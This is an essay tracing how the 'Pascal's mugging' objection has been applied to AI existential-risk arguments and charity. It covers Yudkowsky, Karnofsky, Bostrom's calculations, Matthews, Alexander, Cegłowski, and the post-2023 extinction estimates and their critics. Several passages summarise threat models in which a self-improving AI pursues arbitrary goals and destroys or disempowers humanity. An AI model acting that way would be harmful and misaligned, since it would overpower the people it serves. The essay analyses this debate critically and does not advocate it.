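Asking what would happen if everyone did the same doesn't help much. Two million people giving $100 each would pay for the whole research programme and get a 5% chance of success. If they each funded a different long shot instead, and the long shots were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would also be about 5%.

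The most important difference is how someone could know the numbers. People can check a 5% estimate against the programme's plans, its staff and the record of similar research, then divide it by the budget. For the long shot, somebody has to guess 1 in 40 million directly, and nobody has enough experience with such chances to tell that figure from one a thousand times smaller. Yudkowsky's distinction is therefore a good reply to the small-difference version of the charge when the estimate for the whole effort is sound, but if the 5% is itself a guess, the figure obtained by dividing it by two million is no more reliable.

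The assumption that every dollar counts equally can also be wrong. Karnofsky recorded in his 2011 notes that the institute had no immediate plans for more money. If so, an extra dollar would have added less than the average one.

Yudkowsky recommended comparing existential risk projects by how much each dollar adds to the probability of "an ok outcome", without counting the lives at stake. The projects protect the same future, so its size doesn't affect their ranking. A project that adds a probability of 1 in 2 billion per dollar beats one that adds 1 in 4 billion, whether the future holds ten billion people or 10³⁰. But this method helps only donors who have already chosen to work on existential risk. Anyone comparing AI research with malaria nets, as Karnofsky wanted to do, still has to count the lives at stake.

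Judging the whole route also creates a problem for anyone very pessimistic about AI, because a route that almost certainly fails is a long shot however much danger we are in. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI, and readers discussed whether people should now give up under his old rule. One put the limit for a problem of this size at around 1 in 1,000 and offered to withdraw the objection if the chance of success was above 1%. Another asked whether people should turn to dangers they were more likely to avert. Yudkowsky's reasoning in 2013 suggests they should, because he argued that anyone with a tiny chance of affecting the world's fate should expect to find a larger chance elsewhere.

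### Pascal's Muggle

In May 2013 Yudkowsky returned to the original puzzle. Hanson's leverage penalty divides the probability that you can decide the fate of *N* people by *N*, which protects you from the mugger. *Pascal’s Muggle* examines what happens when someone who accepts the penalty then sees good evidence. (Muggles are the people without magic in the Harry Potter novels.)

The mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. The victim thinks the chance of saving that many people is about one in a googolplex, and refuses. The mugger then tears a hole in the sky, edged with blue fire, and offers to rearrange the planets as well, but the victim still refuses. To find the offer even moderately believable, the victim would need evidence that is about a googolplex times likelier if the mugger is honest than if he isn't. No human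 being can have such evidence, because it is always more likely that all the victim's neurons have misfired and produced the scene by accident.

A few days later, a colleague shows the victim some simple equations that fit everything telescopes have recorded about dark energy. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, but only if we don't destroy ourselves first. Under the same rule, the victim has to reject the equations, however well they fit, because they would make people on Earth too important.

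#### Three repairs

Yudkowsky noticed that the victim might still act sensibly. Suppose the torn sky is *L* times more likely if the mugger is honest. Seeing it raises the probability that he is honest from 1/*N* to about *L*/*N*, and multiplying that by the *N* lives at stake gives about *L* expected lives saved. If *L* is a billion, the victim should pay whether the mugger has promised to save 3↑↑↑3 people or vastly more, because the decision depends only on the strength of the evidence. But the victim pays while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying, and Yudkowsky found this reasoning "overly clever".

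Suppose you put the odds against a claim at a quadrillion to one and then saw evidence favoring it by a billion to one. By Bayes's rule, the odds against it should fall to about a million to one. Yudkowsky thought he would first ask whether he had misjudged the original odds or misread the evidence, because someone with good estimates should almost never end up in this position.

Yudkowsky had made a similar objection in 2011 to Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment. One of Karnofsky's charts combined a prior centred on 0 with an estimate of 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The adjusted value of 5 is five standard deviations from both, so it is very unlikely under either. Yudkowsky thought that anyone facing such a conflict should admit to being confused before taking an average.

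The mugger argues that if a hole in the sky would persuade you, you must already give his story a high enough probability for that evidence to overcome your doubt, and that with 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, this is reason enough to pay. Yudkowsky replied that he would revise his estimate only if he actually saw the hole. He conceded that this is inconsistent by the strict standards of probability theory, but argued that nobody can work out everything their beliefs imply. For example, a mathematician might reasonably give a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then raise that to 91% after seeing a lemma that makes it obvious.

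The leverage penalty also needed a second penalty. On its own, it values the mugger's offer at one expected life for five dollars, which is well worth paying. The victim could instead offer a penny for a five-hundredth as many people, which is five hundred times as probable and so still worth one expected life. A mugger could also name any number, however large. If each possible *N* contributes *N* × 1/*N*, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit. De Blanc had found this kind of problem in 2007. Yudkowsky therefore kept the Solomonoff prior's penalty for complexity as well. Each possibility then contributes roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is its complexity, and those amounts can add up to a finite total.

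Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky had understood his suggestion and that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem, though he expected people to find new cases that caused trouble for it. One reader asked about bystanders who also hear the mugger but have no power over his victims. The penalty lets them believe the mugger's story even though the person he is addressing can't. The reader asked whether the story would suddenly become 3↑↑↑3 times less likely if one of them stepped forward to help. Yudkowsky had called his proposal "recent and weak" and the problem "semi-open", which he later changed to "wide-open".

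#### Why 10⁸⁰ is a small number

Yudkowsky thought that hardly any of this concerned charities, because the puzzle requires numbers much larger than any in astronomy. Under the Solomonoff prior, a story that takes more than 332 bits to describe has a probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A full account of the mugger and the universe he comes from could easily be that long, so a promise to save a googol lives isn't worth five dollars. The prior can't offset a googolplex lives in this way, because no reasonable story takes anything like a googol bits to describe. By this standard, Bostrom's dialogue doesn't contain the original problem, because the mugger offers 10¹⁸ days and Yudkowsky was willing to give a random stranger less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of having such powers.

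He then applied the leverage penalty to our own future. The galaxies we could reach contain something like 10⁸⁰ atoms, and he used that number as a very rough figure for centuries of future life. About 10¹¹ people have lived on Earth so far. If the whole future depends on them, the penalty gives odds of around 10⁶⁸ to one against being one of them. Overcoming those odds takes only 226 bits of evidence. Our eyes send the brain about a million bits a second, so looking around a room is enough to convince you that you are a human being on Earth.

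Karnofsky had made a similar point in March. If someone picks a random whole number up to 10¹⁰⁰ and tells you what it is, you believe them at once, though you would have given that number a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ beforehand. Both men therefore accepted that ordinary evidence can make a very improbable claim believable.

Yudkowsky then imagined that 10,000 people in history make a major contribution to a project that saves the galaxies. Being one of them is ten million times rarer than being human, which adds only about 23 bits to the evidence needed. He suggested that the experience of giving money to an existential risk charity could easily provide that much evidence.

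This second step is much weaker than the first. Visiting a donation page is good evidence that you are a donor, but the 10,000 are people whose project succeeds, and visiting the page doesn't show whether yours will. Karnofsky had doubted that the institute's plan would work, not that he lived on Earth at an important time. Yudkowsky himself warned that applying the post's lessons to actual charities was probably a bad idea.

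A limit of 10⁸⁰ doesn't stop tiny probabilities from dominating a calculation either. A 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives is worth 10²⁰ expected lives, billions of times the number of people now alive. Yudkowsky replied that we should expect to have better opportunities, because early Earthlings are in such an unusual position that they ought to find a "smorgasbord" of ways to affect the future with medium-sized chances of success. Any of these beats a long shot with the same stakes. He may be right, but the size of the universe can't show that a particular research programme is one of these opportunities.

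#### The complaint about the phrase

The earliest known source for Yudkowsky's most quoted complaint about the phrase is a parenthesis in *Pascal's Muggle*, dated 8 May 2013. He wrote that "Pascal's Mugging" had been "completely bastardized to refer to an emotional feeling of being mugged" by high-stakes appeals, whatever their probability, and that this made him regret inventing the term. He partly blamed himself, because his 2007 post hadn't made it clear that the problem came from the mathematics and wasn't limited to muggers. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's Mugging* makes the same complaint more politely, calling it incorrect to apply the term to high stakes regardless of probability.

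The complaint doesn't describe Karnofsky, who was objecting to more than the size of the stakes, though it is fair to people who dismiss an argument because it involves large numbers. In 2010 he had applied the phrase to probabilities supported only by a story, and in 2012 to supporters who said outright that a tiny chance was enough.

Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had said that the problem with Pascal's mugging is the mathematical one, whereas the problem with Pascal's wager is that it shuts down discussion of plausibility and excuses the speaker from providing evidence. This distinction might have helped, since many critics who said "mugging" had the second problem in mind, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was a fault.

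### Where the numbers come from

Yudkowsky came closest to answering the ungrounded-number version of the charge in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, which discusses a story from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Leo Szilard, who had foreseen nuclear chain reactions, wanted Enrico Fermi to take them seriously. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, which he put at ten per cent, that splitting uranium released neutrons and made a chain reaction possible. Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if we may die of it.

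Yudkowsky thought the real mistake was Fermi's estimate of ten per cent, though people could take the episode as a success for multiplying a low probability by a high impact. In his view, existing physics suggested that chain reactions would work, and it would have taken a new discovery to show that they were impossible. He suspected that Fermi had made up a number to suit the role of the sceptic, and would have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand, if he had foreseen Rabi's answer.

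This explains the essay's title. Someone who makes up probabilities that are too low can still respond to real dangers if they also make the mistake of taking tiny probabilities seriously when the stakes are high. If they correct only the second mistake, they will ignore those dangers. Yudkowsky therefore wanted sceptics to stop making up low probabilities too. He objected to listing all the steps a disaster requires without listing the different ways it could happen, and to dismissing Szilard as one more person who thinks the fate of the world depends on him. He tested such rules of reasoning by asking whether following them would doom a planet that really was in danger.

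A commenter defended Fermi's ten per cent estimate for a chain reaction. The commenter argued that ordinary matter is stable and the Earth hadn't blown up, and that without hindsight, one might expect chain reactions to happen either all around us or not at all. In fact they work in concentrated forms of a few isotopes, a narrow range between those two extremes. If the commenter was right, ten per cent was a reasonable estimate, and the physics was less clear-cut than Yudkowsky said.

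The disagreement is over what "existing physics suggests" means, even though the physics was fairly well understood. Yudkowsky's method is harder to apply to AI. Fermi's doubt depended on whether splitting uranium releases neutrons, which physicists could measure and soon did. In 2013 nobody could name a comparable experiment to show whether an AI with human-level abilities would turn against people, or whether the institute's research would prevent it. Yudkowsky's essay gives sceptics good reasons not to invent low probabilities, and those reasons also apply to advocates who invent high ones.

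The institute's replies therefore did little to answer the charge that the probabilities were ungrounded. If the probabilities were "not tiny" or "medium", the argument was not a Pascal's mugging, but readers had little basis for checking those estimates. Yudkowsky said that the two 80% figures in Salamon's calculation, the one under discussion in these threads, looked suspiciously middling, as numbers often do when people unconsciously choose them to sound reasonable.

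## How did journalists and essayists take up the charge in the 2010s?

Journalists and essayists used the charge mainly to complain about invented numbers, and about technologists who had concluded that the best way to help the world was to work on technology. Until 2013 the dispute had mostly involved readers of LessWrong and GiveWell. In August 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews explained Pascal's mugging to general readers of the news site Vox. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar complaint in a popular talk in 2016, though he never mentioned Pascal.

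Both men quoted Nick Bostrom, who wrote a 2009 dialogue in which Pascal reasons that he should give his wallet to a mugger. In 2013, Bostrom himself published a calculation that multiplied a tiny probability by an astronomical payoff.

### Bostrom's calculation

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom asked how much would be lost in an existential catastrophe if we count everyone who would otherwise have lived. He gave several lower bounds on how much life that might be.

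| The future | Bostrom's estimate |
|---|---|
| A billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ lives |
| Biological humans settle the part of the universe we can reach | 10³⁴ years of life |
| Minds running on computers settle it | 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of a hundred years |

Bostrom then multiplied these estimates by small reductions in risk. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, saves an expected 10⁸ of the 10¹⁶ lives on Earth. He correctly described this as at least a hundred times the value of a million lives.

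Critics usually quote his second calculation. He gave the figure of 10⁵² lives only a 1% chance of being right, and supposed that someone cuts the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He wrote that this is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". The sum doesn't come out as printed:

- 1% of 10⁵² lives is 10⁵⁰ lives.
- A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰.
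- The expected number of lives saved is therefore 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³⁰.
- A hundred billion times a billion is only 10²⁰.

The printed result is ten billion times too small. The error makes Bostrom's claim more modest than his figures allow, but it doesn't affect his argument, because 10²⁰ lives and 10³⁰ lives both easily outweigh a billion. Some readers will find this reassuring, while others will wonder how much the argument depends on the numbers if such a large error doesn't change it.

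Bostrom wanted to show that someone who cares about future people should put reducing existential risk ahead of nearly every other way of helping. He wasn't estimating what any real project could achieve. He proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome, but said it was not absolute, since people have other moral aims too. He didn't present the catastrophe itself as a remote possibility. In the same paper, he noted that people who had studied the subject typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20%, though he warned that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement.

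Still, the calculation sets no minimum probability. A reader who accepts it has a reason to prefer a 10⁻²⁰ chance of averting extinction to saving a billion people for certain. In Bostrom's story, Pascal hands over his wallet when the chance of a payoff is far higher than that.

### A weekend at Google

Matthews had written favorably about people who took high-paying jobs to give money to global health charities. From 31 July to 2 August 2015 he attended Effective Altruism Global, a conference on Google's campus in Mountain View, and described it in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Several people there told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with the danger from AI. He called a panel on AI the conference's most hyped event, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?*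 (2015). The panel included Elon Musk, Bostrom, Nate Soares of MIRI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

Matthews wasn't sure that the machines AI risk advocates feared were possible, or that intelligence alone would let them dominate people, and he worried that research meant to prevent the disaster might bring it closer. The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) reprints the reply Matthews commonly got, which was that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing the risk mattered more than global poverty, because 10⁵² future people might depend on it. Karnofsky had objected to the same fallback argument in 2012, when the institute's leaders had already disowned it.

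Matthews answered with a hypothetical wizard who says that humanity will go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. Even if you think there is only a 10⁻¹⁷ percent chance that he is right, the expected benefit is around 10³² lives, so the reasoning Matthews had heard implies that you should pay. He called this a Pascal's mugging, a name he credited to Bostrom, and said that you could use the same logic to defend just about anything.

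The wizard example is a fair reply to someone who has just conceded that the odds are minute, but a poor one to someone who thinks they are 10%, since hardly anyone believes that a wizard has a 10% chance of being right. Matthews used the term "Pascal's mugging" accurately in his setting, because he was reporting what people had said to him.

#### The invented probabilities

Matthews's other argument is more ambitious. He restated Bostrom's calculation for his readers, but changed "a hundred billion times as much" to a hundred billion more lives, a far smaller number. Then he asked where the probabilities came from. Giving $1,000 to MIRI might reduce the chance of AI killing everyone by 10⁻¹⁷. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the gift would save an expected 10³⁵ of them. Or the reduction might be about fifty orders of magnitude smaller, and the expected gain would be less than a trillionth of one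 life.

Matthews did not believe anyone understood the risk well enough to say which figure was right, and he thought the case for donating required knowing. This is the ungrounded-number version of the charge, applied to the effect of a donation. It therefore overlaps with the small-difference version, although Matthews's complaint was that nobody knows how small the difference is.

As it stands, the argument has the same gap as Szabo's. Someone who accepts Bostrom's way of calculating doesn't have to know which of the two figures is correct, because the larger one dominates the average. If a donor thinks they are equally likely, the average is about half of 10⁻¹⁷, and her gift saves an expected 5 × 10³⁴ lives. If she gives the larger figure only a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, the gift still saves an expected 10²⁶ lives.

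Matthews could have made a stronger argument from his own worry that safety research might backfire. If a donation is about as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, then ignorance affects whether to recommend the donation as well as how strongly. The two possibilities probably wouldn't cancel exactly, and with 10⁵² lives at stake, any remainder would be enormous. But the donor would then be acting on a belief that her donation is slightly more likely to help than to harm, and she might have no evidence for that belief.

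The huge number of future lives makes it easy to miss a more ordinary disagreement about how much a donation achieves. If a billion dollars of research cut the risk by one percentage point and every dollar contributed equally, a thousand dollars would cut it by 10⁻⁸.

| Lives counted | Expected lives saved if $1,000 cuts the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ | Expected lives saved if $1,000 cuts it by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
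| 7 billion, roughly everyone alive in 2015 | 0.00000007 | 70 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.1 | 100 million |
| 10⁵² | 10³⁵ | 10⁴⁴ |

With 10⁵² lives in the sum, both figures make the gift look extraordinarily cost-effective, so there seems little reason to argue over which is right. If the sum includes only people alive today, one figure makes the gift nearly worthless and the other makes it excellent. Matthews was right that somebody needs to tell these figures apart, and this matters most to donors who don't rely on Bostrom's larger numbers.

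### Alexander on adding zeroes

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, replied on 12 August 2015 in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He read the smaller of Matthews's two probabilities as 10⁻⁶⁶ and said nobody should ever use a number like that.

To show how small a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance is, Alexander imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI. A tornado sweeps the man into the sky, a meteorite knocks him onto a roof, and terrorists blow up the building. A newspaper lands on his body, reporting an exact tie between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders in the presidential election and lottery numbers that show he has won for the second week running. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who thinks a donation to AI safety has a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of working must therefore think this story is ten times as likely.

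Alexander probably set one of those odds much too low. He put the chance of an election between Trump and Sanders at 1 in 10,000, but the following year Trump won the Republican nomination and Sanders came second in the Democratic race. Correcting the estimate makes little difference to a product of 10⁻⁶⁵. But it was the easiest number in the list to estimate apart from the lottery, so the mistake gives some support to Matthews's doubts about people who put figures on how a donation affects AI.

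Alexander argued more broadly that invented numbers can be useful as long as they are believable. His example came from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to effective altruists, which estimated that an average doctor's treatments add about 4 years of healthy life to the world each year. The same doctor could add 300 by giving away $15,000 of her salary. Both figures are rough, but the second is 75 times the first, so the estimate for treatments could be fifty times too low and donating would still do more good. He thought Matthews had worked backwards, starting from the feeling that AI charities couldn't be much good and adding zeroes until the calculation supported it.

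This is a good reason to reject 10⁻⁶⁶, but it doesn't establish 10⁻¹⁷ or any other figure. The doctor example works because nobody can plausibly move the estimate by a factor of 75. Estimates of what $1,000 does for AI safety could easily differ by a factor of a million, and on Bostrom's figures the difference wouldn't matter, because any chance above 10⁻⁵² means more than one expected life saved. Alexander relied on this when he wrote that you have to stretch your credulity to find numbers at which Bostrom's argument fails.

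He was thus defending the argument even though he had said the AI risk movement "neither depends on it nor uses it very often". Yudkowsky had balked at a probability of 1 in 2,000, so he would hardly have defended a calculation under which donating is still worthwhile at 10⁻⁴⁰.

Matthews and Alexander disagreed about what to do with a number that you can estimate only within a very wide range. Matthews thought nobody should use it to decide where to give money. Alexander thought that if every plausible value in the range leads to the same conclusion, you should at least consider accepting that conclusion, however strange. His examples were conclusions that effective altruists had reached by trusting odd-looking calculations: that a would-be doctor might do more good as a hedge fund manager, that deworming drugs for Africa are a better gift than change for a beggar, and that someone who wants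 to reduce suffering should focus on chickens. Matthews cared a great deal about farm animals, and a critic could use his objections against that cause too.

Alexander also replied to Matthews with the example of an asteroid impact. Scientists can estimate the yearly chance of a giant impact quite well, it is far above 10⁻⁶⁶, and Bostrom's reasoning applies to it just as it does to AI. The example shows that people can care about extinction without relying on an ungrounded number. It doesn't fully answer Matthews, though, because his tiny figures described the effect of a donation, and the chance of an impact doesn't show how much another $1,000 would reduce it.

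Alexander gave less than a third of his donations to charities working on existential risk, although a donor who took the arithmetic literally would have given them everything. He admitted that he couldn't justify the split and called it a "sanity-preserving exception".

#### Did the charge fit?

Ryan Carey, in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), complained that MIRI had rejected this kind of argument years earlier. Another conference attendee replied in the comments that Matthews had attributed the argument to attendees, not to MIRI, and reported hearing it from them too. Both seem to be right, since the charge applied to a number of people at the conference but not to MIRI, which they wanted to fund.

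Carey also thought that Matthews had confused being very uncertain with being very sceptical. If we don't know whether human-level AI is possible, or whether it would overpower us, our estimates should be nearer 50% than 10⁻¹⁵. This reasoning works for those questions but not for the chance that a $1,000 donation succeeds, which, as the same commenter pointed out, nobody would put at 25%. Carey borrowed Robert Wiblin's comparison with election campaigns, from the Overcoming Bias post *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, to show that small chances needn't be Pascalian.

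Another reader asked Carey for evidence that people could change the outcome. He admitted this was harder. Researchers had made some interesting theoretical discoveries, donors had given millions, and dozens of AI experts had lent their support, but none of it yet showed how to build a safe system. He hoped the young and growing field would find a way. At that stage the two sides were discussing what the work had achieved, a discussion that the reply about 10⁵² people tends to prevent.

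Matthews also suspected self-interest. He wrote that computer science majors had "convinced each other" that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research. His suspicion restores a detail that the mathematical versions of the puzzle omit, that the mugger wants the money. Carey replied that critics dismiss people who worry about AI either way, as ignorant if they aren't computer scientists and as self-serving if they are. He was right that a motive doesn't show an argument to be wrong, but it is a sensible reason to look harder at numbers that nobody outside the group can check.

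Other effective altruists were less defensive. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, several of them called the article well worth reading and said the movement should take its criticisms seriously. The complaint about computer scientists spread more easily than the one about probabilities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's summary of the article for charity workers covers the tech workers, the neglected poor and the panel with Musk, but doesn't mention Pascal's mugging.

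### A looser meaning

By September 2015, the new use of the term was common enough that Kaj Sotala had to set it aside when writing about the original problem. In his LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), he told readers that he didn't mean the "bastardized version" that had recently become popular, in which people applied the name to any argument that combined low probabilities with huge stakes. His example was a low chance of preventing unsafe AI.

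Yudkowsky had used the same word in 2013 about people who ignored the probability altogether, whereas the usage Sotala described still requires a low probability. It drops the mugger's freedom to keep raising the prize. Nobody can keep raising the number of people who might live in the future, although an advocate can choose between 10¹⁶ and 10⁵². Sotala knew the original meaning and thought readers were likely to misunderstand him, but his one remark can't show how widespread the looser sense was.

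Sotala proposed ignoring a probability if you wouldn't expect the event to happen even once in your lifetime. Suppose someone offers to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, and you think the offer has a 10⁻²¹ chance of being genuine. If you accepted one such offer every second for sixty years, you would accept about 1.9 billion, and the chance that none paid off would be 99.9999999998%. Expected value is a sensible guide when good and bad luck even out over many bets, but they wouldn't even out over these.

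Commenters objected that, under the rule, people also should not wear seat belts. One imagined a million diseases and an unhealthy diet that raises the chance of each by one in a million. Each risk alone falls below the threshold, but together they are a strong reason to eat vegetables. Donors face the same problem, since the rule can give different answers for a single gift and for the whole programme it helps fund.

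### Cegłowski's talk

Cegłowski, who ran a bookmarking website, spoke at a web developers' conference in Zagreb on 29 October 2016 and published the text on Idle Words as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He criticized Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* from an inside view, which examines the arguments, and an outside view, which considers who is making them and what believing them does to people.

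Cegłowski opened with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. Yudkowsky had used the same episode in 2007 to show that you can't dismiss a catastrophe merely because it would be very large. Cegłowski agreed that the worry was legitimate, but said the physicists could trust their answer because they understood the laws involved. He thought our understanding of the mind was closer to seventeenth-century alchemy.

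#### The inside view

Cegłowski reduced Bostrom's argument to six premises: thinking minds exist; they arise from ordinary physics; many kinds of mind are possible, including some far more intelligent than ours; computers can still become much smaller and faster; an artificial mind would work at a computer's speed; and it would want to keep improving itself. If all six are true, the argument goes, a machine that reaches human intelligence could soon far surpass us. It might then destroy us in pursuit of some arbitrary goal, unless its makers had given it the right values.

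Cegłowski listed eleven objections, many of them jokes with a serious point. He argued that intelligence doesn't guarantee getting your way, since Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked his cat into a carrier, and Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus in the 1930s. An intelligent machine might also have no interest in conquering anything, just as the cleverest person Cegłowski had ever met spent his time playing World of Warcraft. Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip on a desert island, he argued, because much of what we call intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation. He also argued that AI was succeeding by feeding large amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks, which didn't seem to contain any part that a machine could repeatedly adjust to make itself smarter.

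One of Cegłowski's objections seems to support the worry about AI. He wrote that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of giving a self-improving machine a reliable set of values. That is a reason to doubt that safety research will succeed, but it also implies that such a machine, if someone builds it, is more likely to cause a disaster.

Cegłowski gave the tiny-probability version of the charge more support than most critics did, though he put no number on the result. If each of the other ten objections independently halved the chance of disaster, together they would cut it to about a thousandth of what it was, which could still leave millions of expected deaths among people alive today. The real reduction would be smaller, since the objections about the cat and the emus are much the same. Reducing the chance further, to one in a billion, would take a nearly decisive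 objection.

#### The outside view

To explain the outside view, Cegłowski imagined strangers in robes coming to your door to say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Even if you can't find a flaw in their case after an hour, he argued, you should still notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. He knew that he was easy to persuade, and credited an essay by Alexander with the idea that people like him should distrust a brilliant argument for a strange conclusion.

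He came closest to the Pascal's mugging charge in this half of the talk. "Enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities are the hallmark of AI alarmism," he said, and he called this a parlor trick that can persuade people to do strange things. This is plainly the same complaint, though he didn't mention Pascal or the mugger. As evidence, he quoted a passage in which Bostrom imagines future happiness as tears of joy that could fill the Earth's oceans every second for an immensely long time.

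That passage gives an enormous number and no probability. Cegłowski had also told his audience that Bostrom's book presents an intelligence explosion as "both dangerous and inevitable" given modest assumptions. An author who thinks something is nearly inevitable isn't relying on tiny odds, so the description fits Bostrom's 2013 paper, with its billionths, much better than it fits the book.

Cegłowski made a stronger case about how people use the stakes. He said that once trillions of future beings depend on AI research, it stops being rational to work on malaria, war or anything else. He compared this to life under communism, where the authorities excused every shortage by saying that they had to fix the world first. He called the belief in superintelligence a religion, in which people must act immediately because the fate of the world is in the balance, and added, "And of course, they need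 money!" This is the pressure version of the charge, and it is a good description of the people who told Matthews that poverty was a rounding error.

He also made a version of the objection that the numbers are ungrounded, calling AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because no experiment available at the time could test it. Boing Boing (2016), a popular blog, recommended the talk that December and called the idea of apocalyptic AI "fundamentally evidence-free".

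A small group with an alarming message looks much the same from the outside whether it is deluded or early, which is the weakness of the outside view. Matthews had relied on a similar test in 2015. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalled thinking that if AI were really so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for the shock. He took the absence of both as evidence against the people he met in Mountain View. Eleven years later, he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong to dismiss them.

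By then he was working for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, so he was no longer an outsider, but his reasons don't depend on his employer. The people he had met in 2015 included Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student, and Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal. Askell and Shlegeris hadn't yet moved into AI safety full-time, which counts against the suspicion that people worried about AI because it was already their job.

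Matthews took back his belief that powerful AI was too speculative to deserve much attention. He didn't revisit the wizard or the question of how anyone could know what $1,000 would do.

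## What have critics meant by the charge since 2023?

Since 2023, critics have mostly meant that nobody has good evidence for the probabilities. Many prominent advocates now publish estimates of 10% or more, so the tiny-probability version of the charge no longer describes what they say. Karnofsky and Matthews were asking where donors should send their money, but newer critics often ask what a government may forbid, which has to be justified to people who don't share the government's beliefs.

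### Larger numbers from better-known people

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, introduced AI risk to people who had never heard of LessWrong. In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for their work on deep learning. The statement gives no probability and doesn't mention future generations, so it contains nothing like the mugger's calculation.

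*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers with papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The survey shows that such estimates are common outside the AI companies and the old LessWrong circle, but not that they are right, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

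Individual estimates vary far more. Alexander also reports figures from Hinton and from the former OpenAI researchers Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* gives the estimate by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that made headlines in September 2026. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, published his own that October. The two lowest figures below come from a forecasting tournament in late 2022. In it, AI experts and "superforecasters", who are trained in methods that work well for predicting political events, spent months trying to persuade one another.

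| Who gave the estimate | Probability | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
| AI experts in the same tournament (median) | 3% | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI wipes out humanity within ten years |
| Hinton | 10% to 50% | AI destroys humanity |
| Irving | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI |
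| Christiano | 50% | "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level |
| Kokotajlo | about 80% | AI kills everyone |

The estimates cover different events and periods, and Christiano's assumes that human-level AI has already arrived. But none is small enough to be Pascalian. In Bostrom's story, Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise, and even the superforecasters' median is 38 trillion times higher.

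In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) says that his 50% figure isn't meant to be precise and reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain unresolved. A critic can still object, as critics of Pascal's wager did, that using one half this way makes a lack of evidence look like evidence. Irving also urges readers to "resist the temptation to divert urgent discussions toward thorny disputes". Someone making the pressure version of the charge could quote that line against him, though he also gives his reasons for thinking the odds are close to even.

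### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

The fullest statement of the version of the charge that objects to ungrounded numbers is Narayanan and Kapoor's July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They agree that a 10% risk over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, but they argue that nobody can justify the 10%. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecast of AI extinction deserves the same response.

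The essay is about governments' use of such forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would burden everyone who expects to benefit from those models. They don't object to researchers making the forecasts or to companies and other private decision makers using them.

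They argue that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI extinction.

#### Past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of a group of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement. For car accidents, a different choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice matters more in politics. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

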